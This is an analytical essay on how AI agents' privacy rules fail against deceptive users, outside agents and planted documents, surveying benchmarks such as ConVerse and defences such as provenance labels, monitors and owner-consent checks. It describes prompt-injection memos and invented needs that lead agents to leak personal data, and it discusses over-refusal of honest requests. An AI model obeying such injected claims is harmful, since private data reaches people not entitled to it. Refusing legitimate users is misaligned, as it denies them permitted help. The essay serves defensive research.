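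A developer could instead have the agent screen requests for bad motives. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are malicious, and the check catches half of these and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It stops 5 malicious requests and refuses about 50 honest ones (0.05 × 990 = 49.5), so only about one refusal in eleven is correct. Refusing ten honest requests to stop one malicious request isn't worthwhile when the requests are for a work email address, but it may be when they are for a schedule of someone's movements, because granting one malicious request could get that person killed.

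The check does much better if the agent uses it only for high-stakes requests. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 requests are for a profile or schedule of a private person, and all 10 malicious requests are among them. If the agent screens only those 60, it still stops 5 malicious requests but refuses only two or three honest users.

Even this is optimistic, because it allows each user only one attempt. If a malicious user can reword his request and has a 50% chance of success each time, his chance of succeeding within three attempts is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). To prevent this, the developer would have to keep track of refusals, or refuse that type of output whatever reason the user gives.

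The rate of wrongful refusals matters most in this calculation, but researchers don't always measure it. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied requests that honest and malicious people could send in the same words. The filter they built blocked many malicious test requests, but they didn't measure how many harmless ones it would refuse, so they don't claim that safety and usefulness must conflict here. An agent may also be able to give a limited answer that helps an honest user without giving a malicious one much to act on.

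Xu and colleagues also asked 95 people about seven such requests, after explaining that refusing could turn away honest users and answering could help malicious ones. When someone who wanted to protect his personal information asked how scammers obtain it, 56.9% favoured answering and 14.7% favoured refusing. When a worried parent asked for a list of pornographic websites to block, 72.6% favoured refusing. Two thirds of the respondents said a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. None of the seven requests concerned a named private person, so the survey can't show what people would think about Marta's list, but it suggests that a stated good reason doesn't convince everyone that a model should answer.

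### Another party who invents a need

Suppose the user asks his agent to book a hotel room for Marta after her talk. The hotel's agent replies that it needs details of any recent medical treatment, for safety reasons. The user described the task truthfully, but the hotel's agent has misdescribed what the task requires.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed AirGapAgent in 2024 to address this problem. In Dong and colleagues' summary, an outside app changes the apparent context of a conversation so that the agent discloses private data irrelevant to its task. AirGapAgent selects the data the task needs before the other party speaks, and gives the agent in the conversation only that data. For the hotel, that might be Marta's name and the date. The agent then can't reveal the surgery, however persuasive the story about safety is, because it never received that information.

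Choosing the data in advance is difficult. In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2026) doubt that strict filtering beforehand is enough, because the same email often contains both what the task needs and what it doesn't. A task may also need a private fact in a vaguer form. If Marta can't climb stairs after her operation, the agent should tell the hotel that she needs a ground-floor room, but a filter that removed the message about her surgery would also remove the agent's reason to ask for one.

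Their benchmark, ConVerse, tests whether agents can make such distinctions during a conversation. An assistant with access to a user's files plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent, which helps with the plan but also asks for private details. Each of the 611 privacy attacks includes a plausible reason for the request. On the travel tasks, the attacks obtained private details from GPT-5 in 88.5% of cases, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 67.2%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in 55.8% and from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27.6%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

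The more capable models generally leaked more, but the trade-off isn't fixed. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked much less than GPT-5 while completing almost as much of what its travel plans required (95.2% versus 96.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's leak rate fell to 43.5% when it was instructed to consider first whether the task needed the information.

The subject of the false reason also mattered. When attackers sought health information, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in 96.2% of attacks on insurance tasks but in only 50.0% of attacks on house purchases, probably because a medical question sounds normal from an insurer. Gomaa and colleagues point out that the assistants had no way to check the outside agent's claims against a trusted source. These results are a serious problem for purpose rules, because a deceiver who knows the setting can make an excessive request sound like part of it.

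A true need can be more effective than an invented one. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* simulates conversations in which one language model holds private information and another tries to get it. In one case, a student was owed a refund and the billing office needed her bank details, but a fellow student asked for them. The table gives the results for four models, with 27 conversations of each kind per model.

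| Is there a need for the information? | Who asks? | Conversations in which the holder shared it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Someone with no relevant role | 0 to 8 of 27 |
| No | Someone who handles such information elsewhere | 2 to 6 of 27 |
| Yes | The wrong person | 12 to 18 of 27 |
| Yes | The rightful recipient | 27 of 27 |

The models' responses seem to have depended more on whether somebody needed the information than on who was asking, which amounts to half of a purpose rule. The rows used different scenarios, so the need may not explain the whole gap, and the models were fairly old.

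Making the holder more suspicious reduced improper disclosures but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the persona of someone who checks requests, it shared information with the wrong person in 12 conversations instead of 16, but it turned away the rightful recipient in 5 of 27.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, tested stronger deceptions. In their simulations, one person's agent holds some information that a second person may have and some that he may not. His agent asks for all of it. The researchers then used an automated search to find him better tactics, including faking urgency, authority or consent. They compared three defences: an instruction to protect privacy, a second model that blocks improper messages, and a second model that reads each incoming message and advises the agent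 what to share. They later trained or revised each defence on its failures and searched for new attacks against it. The figures are the share of protected items that stayed private.

| Defence | Ordinary requests | Deceptive requests | Deceptive requests, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Privacy instruction | 48.1% | 11.8% | 55.1% |
| Model that blocks messages | 42.3% | 14.6% | 50.3% |
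| Model that gives advice | 66.2% | 32.3% | 79.5% |

Deception cut the protection from every defence by more than half, and training restored much of it. The trained adviser still let the agent share 84.5% of the information the other person was entitled to, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more often. But a fifth of the protected items still leaked, which is a lot when they include credit scores and home addresses.

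The untrained blocking model wrongly classed sensitive data as shareable because no one had blocked the message containing it from reaching the agent. A purpose rule is supposed to prevent this error of treating access as permission. Wen and colleagues also found that training the adviser for privacy alone made it withhold too much. In new scenarios it protected 97.4% of the private items, but the agent shared only 48.0% of what the other person should have received.

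Larger models do better against a party that probes for information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested agents that negotiate, appeal decisions or deal with gatekeepers on a user's behalf. They measured leakage as

*L* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is how damaging secret *i* would be, from 1 to 3, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of it the other party can work out from the agent's reply, from 0 to 1. If a tenant's agent gives away her maximum rent (weight 3) but not her moving date (weight 1), *L* is 0.75.

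Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 19.3%. Training against a simulated opponent cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 37.0% to 5.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 57.7% to 19.0%, and both models also became better at their tasks. The remaining leaks came mostly from saying too much, such as adding an unrequested supporting fact to a proper request. These scores are for single replies, so a patient opponent could learn more over a long exchange.

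Huang and colleagues assume that the user is legitimate and train the agent to protect his interests. This training would help Marta if someone else tried to get her surgery message out of the user's agent and the user wanted it kept private, but not if the user himself were the deceiver, since a more loyal agent might serve him better.

### Documents that claim authority

The third deceiver writes a checklist, memo or web page and waits for the agent to read it, so he never has to speak to the agent.

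Dong and colleagues asked agents to draft a product offer using a customer's profile. They included a memo in the agents' material claiming, in increasingly forceful versions, that the offer form had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In the strongest version, a supposed compliance lead said this requirement overrode other instructions. They separately varied how firmly the application's own rules prohibited sending those details.

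Agents copied at least one protected detail in 20 of 30 sessions with no visible rule and in 40 of 90 with a stated rule. They still did so in 8 of 30 sessions under the strictest wording, which tied permission to the purpose and recipient and ranked the rule above any memo. All eight leaks came from the three Claude models, while the two DeepSeek models had none in 12 sessions. When an agent leaked, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four details.

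The samples are too small to rank the models. A sixth of the sessions contained no memo, only a form with blanks for the details, and the paper doesn't report those sessions separately. Some agents may therefore have filled in the form without a false authority to persuade them. Either way, the result is bad for purpose rules, because the agents broke a rule about purpose that they could see.

A written purpose rule is safer when software enforces it. Dong and colleagues designed a monitor that takes the purpose from the active task, the recipient from the tool's registration and the source from each item's label. It ignores any claims about these in the model's output or in documents, so describing a disclosure as mandatory in a memo doesn't authorise it. The monitor can also trace some conclusions to the data behind them. If the application uses income to place customers in a "premium"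 tier, and permits the use of income for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks the word "premium" in a marketing message.

In a small replay of stored messages, the monitor blocked all 21 that were prohibited and allowed all three that were permitted. This shows that the code works as designed. The researchers haven't yet run the monitor inside a working agent, and it depends on complete labels.

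### What fools a source rule

A source rule can also fail through deception, but the deceiver has to misrepresent where the information came from.

When the model itself applies the rule, it is easy to fool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who wrote a text from how it sounds, even when a tag correctly marks its origin. A model may therefore treat a web page written in the user's style as coming from the user, and wording the rule more carefully will not prevent this.

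Labels kept outside the model, as in CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this weakness because software attaches them according to the channel the text came through.

But an accurate label can still lead to the wrong decision after a leak. Suppose a hospital clerk posts Marta's surgery message on an open web page. A rule that allowed only public information would have kept an agent from using the message the day before. Now the software correctly records that the text came from a public page, and the same rule allows it. The OkCupid release had a similar effect on the restricted profiles.

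A deceptive user can also get around a source rule by publishing the data himself. If he may read a message but not pass it on, he could paste it onto an anonymous page, then ask his agent to include this "public" fact in a report. This is easy, though it takes more work than typing a false sentence, may break the law and can leave evidence. But one leak lets every later user get around the rule, while under a purpose rule each user has to lie to his own agent.

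The software could give every copy of a text the strictest label it has seen on any copy. If the surgery message is in the user's mailbox with a label that restricts it to him, a copy on the web would get the same restriction. This would stop the user's trick if he pasted the text unchanged, but it could fail if he paraphrased the message, and it wouldn't help an agent that had never seen the original. It would also keep the surgery secret after Marta had announced it on her own blog, unless somebody removed the old label.

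Contextual integrity handles leaks better in principle, because posting a confidential message doesn't give readers the right to use it. But the agent has to recognise that the page is a leak, which is much easier with a medical message on an anonymous page than with a home address in a list of addresses.

### Which inputs a deceiver controls

The two rules fail differently because they depend on different inputs. The table assumes that software records where each item came from.

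| Input | A lying user | Another party | The author of a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin of an item | Can't change it | Can't change it | Can't change it |
| Whether a public copy exists | Can post one | Can post one | Can post one |
| Purpose of the task | Can invent it | Can alter it if the agent accepts changes midway | Can alter it if the agent obeys the document |
| Role of the recipient | Can invent it unless someone verifies it | Can invent it unless someone verifies it | Can invent it unless someone verifies it |

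The bottom two rows matter most to a purpose rule, and a developer can make both harder to fake.

An agent can guard against a misdescribed task by verifying the role of the person asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers put sensitive emails in the mailbox of an agent's owner, and someone else then asked the agent for them. The agent returned messages that included an unredacted Social Security number and bank account number. Checking that the person asking was the owner would have prevented the disclosure without any judgment about purpose.

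Verification helps only if the agent acts on the result. In the refund conversations, the holder already knew that the person asking was a fellow student and sometimes gave her the bank details anyway. Software would have to compare the verified role with a list of permitted recipients, which brings the purpose rule closer to a provenance label. A genuine role also doesn't prove a good purpose, since the sergeant in *Van Buren* was a serving police officer when he searched the licence-plate database in exchange for money.

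The other way is to fix the purpose before anyone else can influence it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) does this with a prompt instructing the agent that nothing the other party says, including claims of rank or urgency, overrides the user's briefing. The agent also must not confirm that private information exists, so when it declines to discuss a subject, it doesn't list what it is withholding.

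A prompt like this works only if the model follows it. When Huang and colleagues tried a prompt from earlier work on loyalty with Qwen3-4B, leakage fell only from 57.7% to 51.0%, while the task score fell from 52.5% to 36.2%. A larger model might follow such a prompt much better. Request certificates are more reliable because a gateway outside the model derives them from the user's message.

Fixing the purpose at the start is inconvenient when a real need arises later. If the student's agent had started the conversation only to compare guitar courses, the billing office's later request for bank details would fall outside that purpose, although the office would be entitled to them. The agent would have to ask her permission. That seems reasonable for bank details, but an agent that asked about every new need would soon become a nuisance.

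Neither a fixed purpose nor a certificate stops a user who lies from the start, because both protect whatever purpose he states. Verifying roles would catch the user who poses as a coach, but not one who claims no role and pretends he wants to surprise an old friend.

Another defence gives a say to the data's owner, the person it describes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes two deceptions that together defeated ordinary written rules about consent. In one, the attacker claimed that the owner had already agreed and that the matter was urgent. In the other, the attacker posed as the owner to give consent, then cited that consent under his own name. Both failed against a procedure with two fixed steps. The agent first checks who sent the request and ignores impersonators and forwarded consent. It then asks the owner directly and shares nothing until the owner replies.

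This would work for the list of Marta's mornings, even against a user with a completely convincing story. His agent would write to Marta, who would learn that someone had asked and would presumably refuse. But asking her before looking up her work email address would be absurd, and a buyer checking for fraud has good reason not to let the seller decide what he may see in the property register. Somebody therefore has to choose in advance which requests need consent, and the user's stated reason should not influence that choice.
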